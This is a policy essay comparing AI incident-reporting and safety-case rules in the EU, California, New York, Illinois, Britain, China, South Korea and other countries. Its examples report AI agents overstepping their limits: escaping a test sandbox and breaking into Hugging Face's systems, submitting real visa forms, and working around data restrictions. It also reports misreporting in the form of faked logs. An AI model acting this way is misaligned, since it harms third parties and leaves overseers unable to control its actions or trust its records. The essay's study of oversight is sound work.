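Anthropic could run this search only because it had kept the transcripts. This is a good argument for GovAI's proposal that the law specify which data developers must preserve. The faked logs at OpenAI suggest that developers should also keep some records where their agents can't alter them. A law could reasonably start with records of internal tests, which raise fewer privacy problems than customers' conversations.

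A reliable way to trace agents to their source would help outsiders. For example, the owner of a neglected website who finds thousands of strange posts may have no idea which company to call. But tracing would work mainly for developers that cooperate, since someone running a copied model on their own computer could remove the identifying marks.

Rules for frontier developers also miss many agents. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June demonstration in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device. The paper argues for independent incident reporting that doesn't rely on the largest companies. The German wiki case supports this argument, since independent researchers noticed what OpenAI had missed.

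Arnold and Llerena worry that a badly written reporting duty could make companies look less carefully for risks. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum standard for them, it can avoid reporting by doing fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for assessments and regular reports on internal models, whether or not there has been an incident. They also think anonymous and combined reports would help, because a company wouldn't suffer for looking hard and finding a problem.

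### Lowering the threshold

Both proposals would cover events that happen inside the company and hurt nobody. Arnold and Llerena would choose which events to include by how much a report would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security.

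This principle is sensible, but a company's lawyers would struggle to apply it within 72 hours because they would have to guess what would surprise the government. Arnold and Llerena's answer is to let a regulator refine the list over time and drop types of event once everybody understands them. That flexibility is useful, but it could delay a usable definition for a long time, as has happened with CISA's rule on cyber incidents.

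A legislature could avoid some of the delay by stating in the law itself that a developer must report if its agent gains unauthorised access to someone else's computer system. That rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face and the incidents at Google, and probably the German wiki, whether or not the model was on sale. It wouldn't clearly have covered the visa applications, since anyone can use the State Department's form. Covering those would have required a broader rule on near misses.

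The main objection to a broader rule is that the regulator would receive far more reports than it could read. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. If companies reported 30,000 of them and an official spent two hours on each, the work would take 60,000 hours, or about 35 people working full-time for a year, and most of that time would be spent reading about trivial mistakes.

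The objection is a good reason not to require a separate report on every episode, but a much weaker reason to ignore near misses, because a developer can group similar ones. Anthropic did this voluntarily in its October report, sorting the behaviour into four categories, such as submitting real forms and working around restrictions on data, and giving examples. A regulator could ask for a similar summary every three months, with the number of cases in each category, and keep the short deadlines for serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena likewise think that many events, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, could have fairly relaxed deadlines so that staff can concentrate on stopping the damage.

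### What a report should say

Even if the Hugging Face attack had met California's threshold, OpenAI could have complied with a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena list the questions that would have remained, some of which come from the AI researcher Stephen Casper:

- How hard was it to escape from the sandbox?
- Did the agents' instructions put them under strong pressure to succeed?
- How did the models and their safeguards differ from those on sale?
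- How long did OpenAI take to notice the attack, stop it and warn those affected?
- Had anything similar happened before?
- What would OpenAI change before it resumed testing?

What other companies should do could depend heavily on how well OpenAI's sandbox was built. If OpenAI left an obvious gap, they might only need to check their own test environments for the same mistake. If the sandbox was well built and the agents got out anyway, every developer that relies on a similar one is at risk too.

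The EU asks for much more than California does. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies have to be precise about the measures they plan to take. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require developers to routinely share lessons with each other. GovAI wants someone to check that developers carry out their repairs and to pass the lessons on to the rest of the industry.

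Detailed reports can also reveal security weaknesses. In its October report, Anthropic didn't name the organisations whose websites its models had misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason. But the White House task force had told the company it expected "immediate and full transparency" towards the public as well as the organisations involved.

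Confidential reporting solves only part of this problem. Arnold and Llerena want officials to pass information to governors, legislatures, the federal government and close allies, because a report that sits unread in a state office is of little use. They also want clear rules on confidentiality, but every additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely. One compromise is to share the details of a flaw only with whoever has to fix it until it is fixed, as security researchers often do already. Officials could share the rest of the report immediately. For example, they could tell other developers that an agent looked for a live form when its practice copy failed to load, without revealing anything about how to attack the State Department.

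### Investigating without punishing honesty

OpenAI decided who could investigate the Hugging Face attack, which days they could examine and which subjects they had to avoid. The investigation was valuable, and OpenAI deserves some credit for allowing it, since nothing required it to. But a company under investigation shouldn't normally set the scope. EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation either. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation.

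GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and Arnold and Llerena would give authorities the power to obtain information that companies haven't volunteered. Either change would have let someone ask about OpenAI's response to the irregular activity in May, which METR's team had agreed not to examine.

However, giving investigators more power could make companies less willing to report incidents. Arnold and Llerena note that while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. Anthropic's experience in October is an example. It told the government about 20 visa applications that nobody had processed. The task force publicly described this and the company's other incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", and declared that notification was "not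 optional". Another company's lawyers might well conclude that it is safer not to report.

Companies would be taking a risk by staying silent if outsiders could find the evidence, as they did on the German wiki. But if an incident leaves no trace outside the company, only the company can reveal it. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

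The European Commission has tried to reassure companies that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps, but it doesn't promise leniency. GovAI's safe harbour would go further, though much would depend on its details. American pilots lose their immunity if the event involved a crime or an accident. If AI law copied that exception word for word, companies might still be afraid to report attacks like the one on Hugging Face, because breaking into another company's systems is a crime when a person does it.

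A government could instead waive its own fines for companies that report promptly and honestly, but leave victims free to sue. OpenAI would have had less to fear from regulators, and Hugging Face could still have claimed compensation. OpenAI's lawyers would probably have worried about giving Hugging Face a written account of everything that went wrong. The law could address this concern by barring the report from use as evidence in a lawsuit, while still letting a court order the company to produce the underlying logs.

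## What have governments outside the EU and the US adopted?

Britain developed the offshore safety case and funds research on adapting it to AI, but no British law requires a frontier developer to write a safety case or report an AI incident. China checks many AI services before release, though mainly for unacceptable content. South Korea's law has the same computing threshold as California's, but it requires less detail and its fines are very small.

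| Country | Before release | After an incident | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing | No duty specific to AI | Policy, with no bill yet |
| China | Security assessment and registration of many public services | Serious cybersecurity incidents within hours; illegal AI output | Law, plus guidance on catastrophic risk |
| South Korea | Risk management for the largest models | A system for monitoring and responding, with no set deadline | Law, with a grace period on fines |
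| Japan | Cooperation with government policy | No AI-specific deadline | Law without penalties |
| Vietnam | Duties that depend on the level of risk | Notice of serious incidents | Law |
| India | No safety argument | Attacks on AI systems within six hours | Cybersecurity rules |

### Britain's missing bill

The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. In January 2025 it agreed with a Commons committee that Britain needed AI-specific legislation and said it would shortly consult on proposals, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Peers were still asking about the consultation on 4 June 2026, when Lord Watson asked why ministers had dropped the promise (Hansard, 2026).

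The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. The government therefore wants them to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. This approach is reasonable for recruitment software or a tool for reading X-rays, but it works much less well for a decision made inside a frontier developer. A financial regulator can ask a bank how it uses Heron, the hypothetical office agent, but it isn't responsible for asking Heron's developer why two-hour trials seemed long enough.

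The same gap exists for incident reporting. If Heron broke into a British supplier's system, the supplier might have to report a data breach, but Heron's developer would have no AI-specific duty to tell anyone. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned in 2024 that the technology ministry had no central, up-to-date picture of AI incidents. The centre wanted the government to learn about new kinds of harm through a reporting system rather than from the news.

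After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, chair of the UK Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the government still considered companies' voluntary commitments sufficient.

### Why testing stayed voluntary

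Britain's main safeguard is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models with their developers' consent. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government says the findings have led companies to change their models before release.

Narayan defended this arrangement most fully in July, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had a law giving it access to models before release. He said Britain was also the only country outside the United States to test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI at that stage. It had done this by building an institute that the companies wanted to work with, so he asked what making access compulsory would add. He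 didn't rule out putting the arrangement into law later.

Charlie Maynard, a member of the committee, thought Britain was relying on American goodwill. He said that AISI had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked, and that it had produced only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. But he accepted that Britain couldn't stop a release. He said it couldn't stop capable Chinese models that anyone can download either, so the country also had to become more resilient.

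In May 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were already worried about relying on developers to grant access to their models voluntarily. They asked the next government to name any developers that had refused access before release, contrary to the agreement reached at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and to publish their reasons.

Narayan has a reasonable point about compulsory testing. A company that now gives AISI generous access might give only the legal minimum if Parliament made testing compulsory. But the argument barely applies to safety cases or incident reports, because a developer can explain in writing why it thinks a model is safe, or report that an agent has escaped, without handing over the model. The EU code of practice already calls for both from the same companies.

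A British reporting rule would miss many incidents abroad, but it could still bring in reports from companies that sell AI in Britain. So being unable to stop Chinese models isn't much of an objection to reporting either.

Jurisdiction is probably part of the reason Britain legislated for oil platforms but not for AI. A North Sea platform stands in British waters, where the safety regulator can send inspectors and order a shutdown. Narayan told the committee that none of the leading AI companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there, which limited what the government could do. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Parliament also acted on offshore safety after 167 people died on Piper Alpha, and no AI accident has put it under similar pressure.

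In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti asked the minister, Narayan, why Britain approved medicines before sale but had no such regime for AI. He answered that AI was much more like the internet than like medicine, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said regulators check compliance with most of the relevant laws after release. A frontier model does resemble the internet in its range of uses, but like a medicine it has an identifiable developer that can test it before selling it, and that similarity matters more to a safety case.

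Another argument against regulation is economic. In the June debate Lord Young said that more regulation was the last thing a growing sector needed, and that compliance costs would favour big companies. He took Anthropic's decision to let AISI test Mythos as evidence that developers have commercial reasons to care about safety. Lord Watson drew the opposite conclusion from the same company's caution, since a less careful developer might have released the model. One company's good conduct can't settle the question, because the case for a legal duty rests mostly on how other developers might behave.

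### A call for a bill, and the Manchester Compact

On 14 September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) says British regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those with unacceptable risks. The committee wanted a single independent AI regulator, duties at every stage from design to use, a ban on some uses, and prior approval for some high-risk systems.

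The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Its summary of the proposed bill doesn't mention safety cases or a duty to report incidents, so prior approval wouldn't necessarily depend on a safety case. The committee's risk levels and prohibited uses look like the EU AI Act's, though the summary doesn't name the Act as its model. In the summary, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that nowhere in the world had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose.

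The government was still undecided that month. In a letter to another committee chair, Narayan (2026) said he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Yet on 28 September a Foreign Office minister repeated the policy of regulating most AI at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain also hadn't signed a Finland-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory measures before release. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

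The UK government formally replied to the human rights committee on 20 November, emphasising the role of existing specialist regulators. Nine days later, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

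Burnham responded on 30 November with a plan for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
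- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second principle is the nearest Britain has come to a duty to report AI incidents. It doesn't yet define an incident, set a deadline for developers to report one or specify who should receive the report. The third principle could lead to something like a safety case, because an outside expert needs to see the developer's reasoning to check it. Burnham told MPs that such experts might even work inside the AI labs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

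Burnham wants agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 and indicated that common principles should come before a British AI bill, though he acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards sooner. There is no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Regulators could not fine anyone under a G20 agreement without national laws to enforce it, so waiting for the summit could delay a British reporting duty until well after 2027.

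Another bill already before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would require reports of serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. It would cover essential services such as health, energy and water, as well as data centres and managed IT providers. If an AI agent attacked a hospital, the hospital might have to report it, but the bill isn't designed to make the agent's developer explain what went wrong. Burnham accepted that the bill didn't fully deal with the wider problems of AI.

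Burnham credited the Compact to discussions with AISI, the AI companies and other leaders. He took the word "guardrails" from President Trump, but he didn't say any of the four principles came from another country's law. Liam Byrne, whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, told him the principles echoed many of its recommendations.

### China's cybersecurity reports

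China's fastest reporting deadlines come from a general cybersecurity regulation, which has applied since November 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident. Most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. They must send a fuller account within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

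The regulation defines incidents broadly enough to include some AI failures. It covers harm to networks, data or services from attacks, human error, software defects and other causes. But an incident has to be fairly large. The thresholds include a leak of at least a million people's personal data and direct losses of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Heron's theft of several thousand records would fall far short of the first.

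The duty also falls on whoever runs the affected network. If a Chinese developer's agents attacked another company, the victim might have to report within four hours, while the developer could argue that it had nothing to report because its own network was working normally. The regulator would learn of the break-in, but perhaps not that an AI agent had escaped from a test and caused it.

### China's AI rules and guidance

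China's main AI-specific rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, issued in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers must register models that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values", doesn't discriminate and is adequately reliable. If a provider later discovers illegal content, the Interim Measures require it to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

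This gives Chinese officials more control over releases than their counterparts in the EU or California have. But a developer can pass without arguing that its model cannot help with a biological weapon or escape its operator's control. The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

The tests reflect this difference in purpose. Official technical guidance from February 2024 required testers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank, and a model passed if at least 90% of its answers were acceptable. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for a rule about offensive text, but passing a test that allows it would be useless as evidence that a model won't help someone make a nerve agent. A recommended national standard for generative AI followed in April 2025. It covers 31 risk categories, including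 discrimination and commercial fairness, and applies from the collection of training data to monitoring after release.

Chinese officials recognise the more extreme risks. A national emergency plan issued in February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases for monitoring and prevention. The non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and China's cyber emergency team updated that September, discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

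The same committee issued guidelines on responding to generative AI emergencies. They sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated monitoring of user prompts and model outputs. They also set out steps for providers to prepare for emergencies, watch for warning signs, respond, and review their own performance afterwards. The guidelines are closer to a frontier incident system than anything in the Interim Measures, but they too are only guidance. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks but did not make the guidelines binding.

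Regulators can still act quickly when they object to how an AI system is used. Early in 2026, after the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese technology companies and local governments, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. China's cyber emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. The regulators were responding to how organisations deployed the agent, and didn't need a safety case from its developer.

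### What Chinese companies have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix the risks they found. Five more companies signed an updated version in July 2025, which mentions the misuse of AI in high-risk settings.

A more detailed framework came out the same month from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It sets "yellow lines", which call for stronger protection and oversight, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. One red line concerns making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. Crossing it can lead to restrictions on a model's release or further development. Other companies do not have to follow the framework.

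There is little public evidence that companies have followed through. Three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote, and neither had several Western signatories. A Concordia survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without releasing the results, so outsiders can't tell what it found or what it would do about it.

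Zhang and colleagues want the Chinese government to require evaluations for catastrophic risk and make frontier developers maintain a safety framework. They argue that such frameworks would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's emergency system. This is a sensible way to introduce the idea because officials already know the system. However, China would need a further requirement to get safety cases from developers.

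The evidence of foreign influence varies. The four phases in the guidelines on AI emergencies come from China's own Emergency Response Law, which covers natural disasters and accidents. A November 2025 report from a government-affiliated research institute cites risk assessment frameworks from the EU, Britain and AI companies. This shows that its researchers had read the frameworks, but not that regulators copied them. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed directly to an international text. Zhang and colleagues describe other jurisdictions as reaching similar conclusions independently.

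### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training took more computing operations than a limit set by decree, and the government set that limit at 10^26. Exceeding the limit is not enough by itself, because the decree's criteria also include how advanced the technology is and whether it could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

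A company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of all this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative, whose duties include submitting those results.

This gives the ministry a submission to read, which Britain's government can't demand. But unlike the EU code, the article doesn't clearly require the developer to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the ministry doesn't have to approve the submission before the model is released. Heron's developer could report that it had tested for computer intrusion, found no serious ability and put a monitoring team in place. The ministry would have to decide for itself whether to ask about the two-hour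 limit on the trials.

The incident duty is also weaker than its name might suggest. After Heron's break-in, the developer would need a working system for detecting and handling the incident, but Article 32 sets no separate 72-hour or 15-day deadline for reporting it. A ministry that reads the developer's risk-management results might learn of the break-in, but perhaps long after the warning could have helped other companies.

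The government announced a grace period of at least a year on fines and said it would open investigations only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. For a breach of Article 32, the ministry would normally have to order the company to correct the problem first and could fine it only if it didn't comply. The EU's maximum is several hundred times higher, even without counting fines based on a percentage of turnover.

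A frontier developer could easily afford $20,000, so the law will depend on companies wanting to comply or fearing bad publicity. The grace period gives the ministry time to learn what a good submission looks like. It would be more useful for the ministry to question developers closely about their first submissions during that year, as British inspectors did with refinery operators, than to wait for an accident.

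Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations matches California's, but Korea may not have copied it from California, because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used the same figure for reporting requirements. Korea also has duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, which resemble the EU's rules on high-risk systems. The Korean act doesn't cite the California or EU law as a source, but statutes seldom cite their sources, so ministry papers or the drafters' accounts would be better evidence of whether Korea borrowed from either.

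### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which came fully into force in September 2025, asks companies to cooperate with government policy but compels them to do very little. Officials can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, then give companies guidance and advice. The act has no penalties, no computing threshold and no requirement to submit a safety case.

Officials could investigate Heron's break-in under these provisions if they heard about it, but the developer wouldn't have to tell them within a set time. The government's separate guidelines for AI businesses, which are also voluntary, recommend managing risks and sharing information about incidents.

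Japan's rules have clearer international links than South Korea's. The act requires the government to prepare guidelines consistent with international norms, and the business guidelines draw on the Hiroshima Process, a set of G7 principles for advanced AI. Japan chaired the G7 when the group launched the process in 2023, so Japan helped write the principles that it later used at home.

### Six other countries

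Vietnam has gone further than Japan by making incident reporting a legal duty. Its AI law took effect in March 2026 and sorts systems by risk. After a serious incident, developers and providers must act to fix, suspend or withdraw the system and notify the authorities. This duty could cover a frontier model, but the law doesn't focus on catastrophic risks or on a developer's argument that its model is safe. Its risk levels resemble the EU's, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish that Vietnam copied them.

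India has one of the shortest deadlines. Since 2022 its cyber emergency team has required organisations to report listed cybersecurity incidents, including attacks and suspicious activity affecting AI systems, within six hours of noticing them. If criminals stole Heron's weights, the developer might have to report the theft by that deadline. If Heron broke into somebody else's system, the duty to report would fall more clearly on the victim. India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, recommend a national database of AI incidents but don't require anyone to report to it.

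Singapore has relied on guidance. Its 2024 governance framework for generative AI recommends incident reporting and independent testing, but companies aren't legally required to follow it. The framework refers to the EU AI Act when it discusses legal reporting requirements, which shows that its drafters had looked abroad, although they didn't adopt the EU's reporting duty.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate text would require companies to notify the authorities of serious incidents and would put extra duties on "general-purpose models with systemic risk", a phrase that also appears in the EU AI Act. The shared wording is stronger evidence of borrowing than a shared concern about safety would be, but confirming it would require checking the drafting record.

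Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required companies to notify a minister if a high-impact system caused material harm or was likely to. The words "likely to" could have covered some near misses. The bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, leaving Canada with a voluntary 2023 code for generative AI.

In September 2024, Australia proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, including testing and risk management. In December 2025, it set them aside in its national AI plan, which relies instead on existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new AI safety institute.

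## Which parts of these rules have passed from one jurisdiction to another?

The clearest copying has happened inside the United States. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. In March 2026, New York replaced its frontier AI law with a text based on California's, and in July Illinois enacted a law that draws on both. Readers can compare these statutes line by line, which gives much stronger evidence of copying than a shared phrase in Brazil's bill or a shared number in South Korea's decree.

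### New York copied California twice

New York's legislature passed its first RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. That version already looked Californian. It banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm", and both terms are central to SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom had vetoed the year before. The text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), differed from SB 53 in several other ways:

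- It applied to any developer that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, whatever its revenue.
- It covered smaller models made by distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million.
- It required reports of stolen weights, failed controls and actions no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt, provided the event was "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.
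- It allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with a minimally changed SB 53, according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Her stated reason, in a statement carried by IAPP, was to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while Washington failed to act. In its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), the industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment as a way to reduce "patchwork policy".

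AI companies had also been lobbying Hochul to remove the release ban, Finger Lakes Public Radio (2025) reported. A group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. Both supporters and opponents of the bill held fundraisers for the governor, whose spokesperson told Lapowsky that donations had no effect on her decisions. It's hard to say how much the lobbying mattered, because the companies' interests and the governor's stated reason both favoured California's text.

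City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists a few things legislators won back: the 72-hour deadline, a new office with broader authority than California's, and two changes of wording. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" risks. Gluck suspects that the change of verb makes no practical difference. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March.

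Some published accounts of what New York dropped from its frontier AI law are wrong. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amendment removed an annual audit and whistleblower protections, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also describes an audit duty. The bill the legislature passed contains neither provision. Both law firms may have worked from an earlier draft. Before asking why another jurisdiction dropped a rule, a government should check that the passed bill contained it.

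### What Illinois took from each state

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a bill from February, followed California closely. It included "ILCompute", a counterpart to CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 proposed. The law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, SB 315, leaves out the cluster and takes more from New York.

| Feature of SB 53 | New York's final law | Illinois | Reason on record |
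|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Same | Same | New York: a shared benchmark with California |
| Revenue threshold | Same | Same | As above |
| Incident definition | Same, word for word | Same, word for word | As above |
| 15-day deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours | New York: legislators insisted on it |
| Reports go to the emergency office | New office in the financial regulator | Emergency agency and attorney general | New York: a dedicated office to promote transparency and safety |
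| No audit | No audit | Yearly outside audit | Illinois: only general ones, such as accountability |
| Whistleblower protection | None | Close to California's | None given |

SB 315 also copies New York's fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and New York's requirement that large developers file a disclosure statement. The bill's incident form comes from California.

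The audit requirement seems to have originated in Illinois, but some of its wording appeared earlier in New York. Illinois requires the developer to keep the audit report for as long as the model is "deployed plus 5 years" and publish a copy "with appropriate redactions". The first version of New York's law used nearly the same phrases for safety protocols, but the final law contains neither. Illinois's drafters had probably read the discarded text. If so, a country looking for rules to copy might also benefit from reading bills that failed.

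Pritzker justified the law by saying that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar, according to Capitol News Illinois. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that she wanted safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". These are reasons to have a law, but they don't explain why Illinois chose one recipient or deadline over another.

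Assembling a law from other laws can also produce mistakes. As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* exempts whistleblowers' reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests. But the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 provides only that the act's duties add to those in other laws. Someone probably renumbered the sections and missed a reference. A court would most likely work out what the legislature meant, but an employee deciding whether to report an employer might not want to rely on that.

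### Copying a definition also copies its gaps

New York and Illinois both adopted California's incident definition unchanged. When California officials concluded in August that the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet SB 53's threshold, their reasoning therefore applied equally to the other two states' laws. Governor Pritzker had signed Illinois's law, SB 315, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

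New York's first version would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI's agents hacked another company without any user asking them to, which seems fairly good evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. If New York had kept that version, it would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it and about four months before the attack became public. OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Its lawyers could still have disputed whether the evidence of increased risk was "demonstrable", or whether the models were operating in New York, but their case would have been much weaker than it was in California.

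New York therefore replaced a definition that covered near misses with one that mostly doesn't, largely for the sake of uniformity. A uniform definition makes it easier for companies to train staff to recognise reportable events, but the three states could have been just as uniform with a better one. Now all three legislatures have to amend their laws to close the gap, just as the states that copied California's breach-law exemption for encrypted data had to amend theirs one by one.

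### Is there a Sacramento effect?

In 1995 the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", in which a large market with strict rules leads other places to tighten theirs. His best-known example was car emissions. In *The new frontier*, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call New York's amendment "a remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", a name taken from California's capital.

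There is very strong evidence that California's text displaced New York's. The proposal copied California's law nearly verbatim, the governor credited California, and the definitions match. This is a "California effect" if the phrase means only that one state's text replaced another's, but Vogel used it to describe rules becoming stricter. New York's rules became weaker in most respects when it adopted California's text, and Illinois then went beyond both states. Assembly Member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that New York had shown California's SB 53 was "not the ceiling". That was a generous reading of the changes to New York's bill, but Illinois's audit requirement makes it more plausible.

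Lapowsky also questions how much a copy achieves. When states copied each other's privacy laws, each new law gave that state's residents rights they hadn't had. SB 53 instead puts duties on companies, and the large American developers already had to comply in California, so a copy in New York mainly lets a second attorney general sue them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three laws as "essentially a national framework", but California had already produced most of that effect alone. New York's law isn't wholly redundant, because it adds a shorter deadline and a regulator that can write further rules.

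There is little sign so far that other countries are copying California's rules. A foreign bill would be good evidence of copying if it reproduced something distinctive, such as SB 53's condition that a model's deception counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it. A matching number, like South Korea's threshold, isn't enough. The text may still spread within the United States. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions similar bills in Michigan, and the FRONTIER Act in Congress borrows much of the states' incident definition.

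### Is there a Brussels effect?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's influence on rules elsewhere. This happens when other governments adopt EU law, or when companies follow EU rules worldwide because running separate versions of a product costs more.

The first form is hard to find in the American AI laws. The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of theirs, its list of incidents is different, and none of the three states requires a developer to justify its risks to a regulator. SB 53's opening findings, in AGORA's copy, credit a Californian expert group and AI companies' practice but don't mention the EU.

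Matching deadlines are only modest evidence that one jurisdiction copied another. California gives developers 15 days to report, as the EU generally does for high-risk AI systems, but 15 days is a natural period to write into a statute. New York's 72-hour deadline matches the one in EU data protection law, but New York's financial regulator already used 72 hours for cyberattacks on banks. Suppose one in five independently drafted laws would set 15 days anyway. A match is then at most five times more likely with copying than without it. A whole paragraph in the same words is far stronger evidence, because two drafters would almost never write it independently.

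SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider thresholds in international standards when it reviews the law's definitions. It also requires developers to explain how they incorporate such standards into their frameworks. If the EU's approach became an international standard, it could influence California through either requirement.

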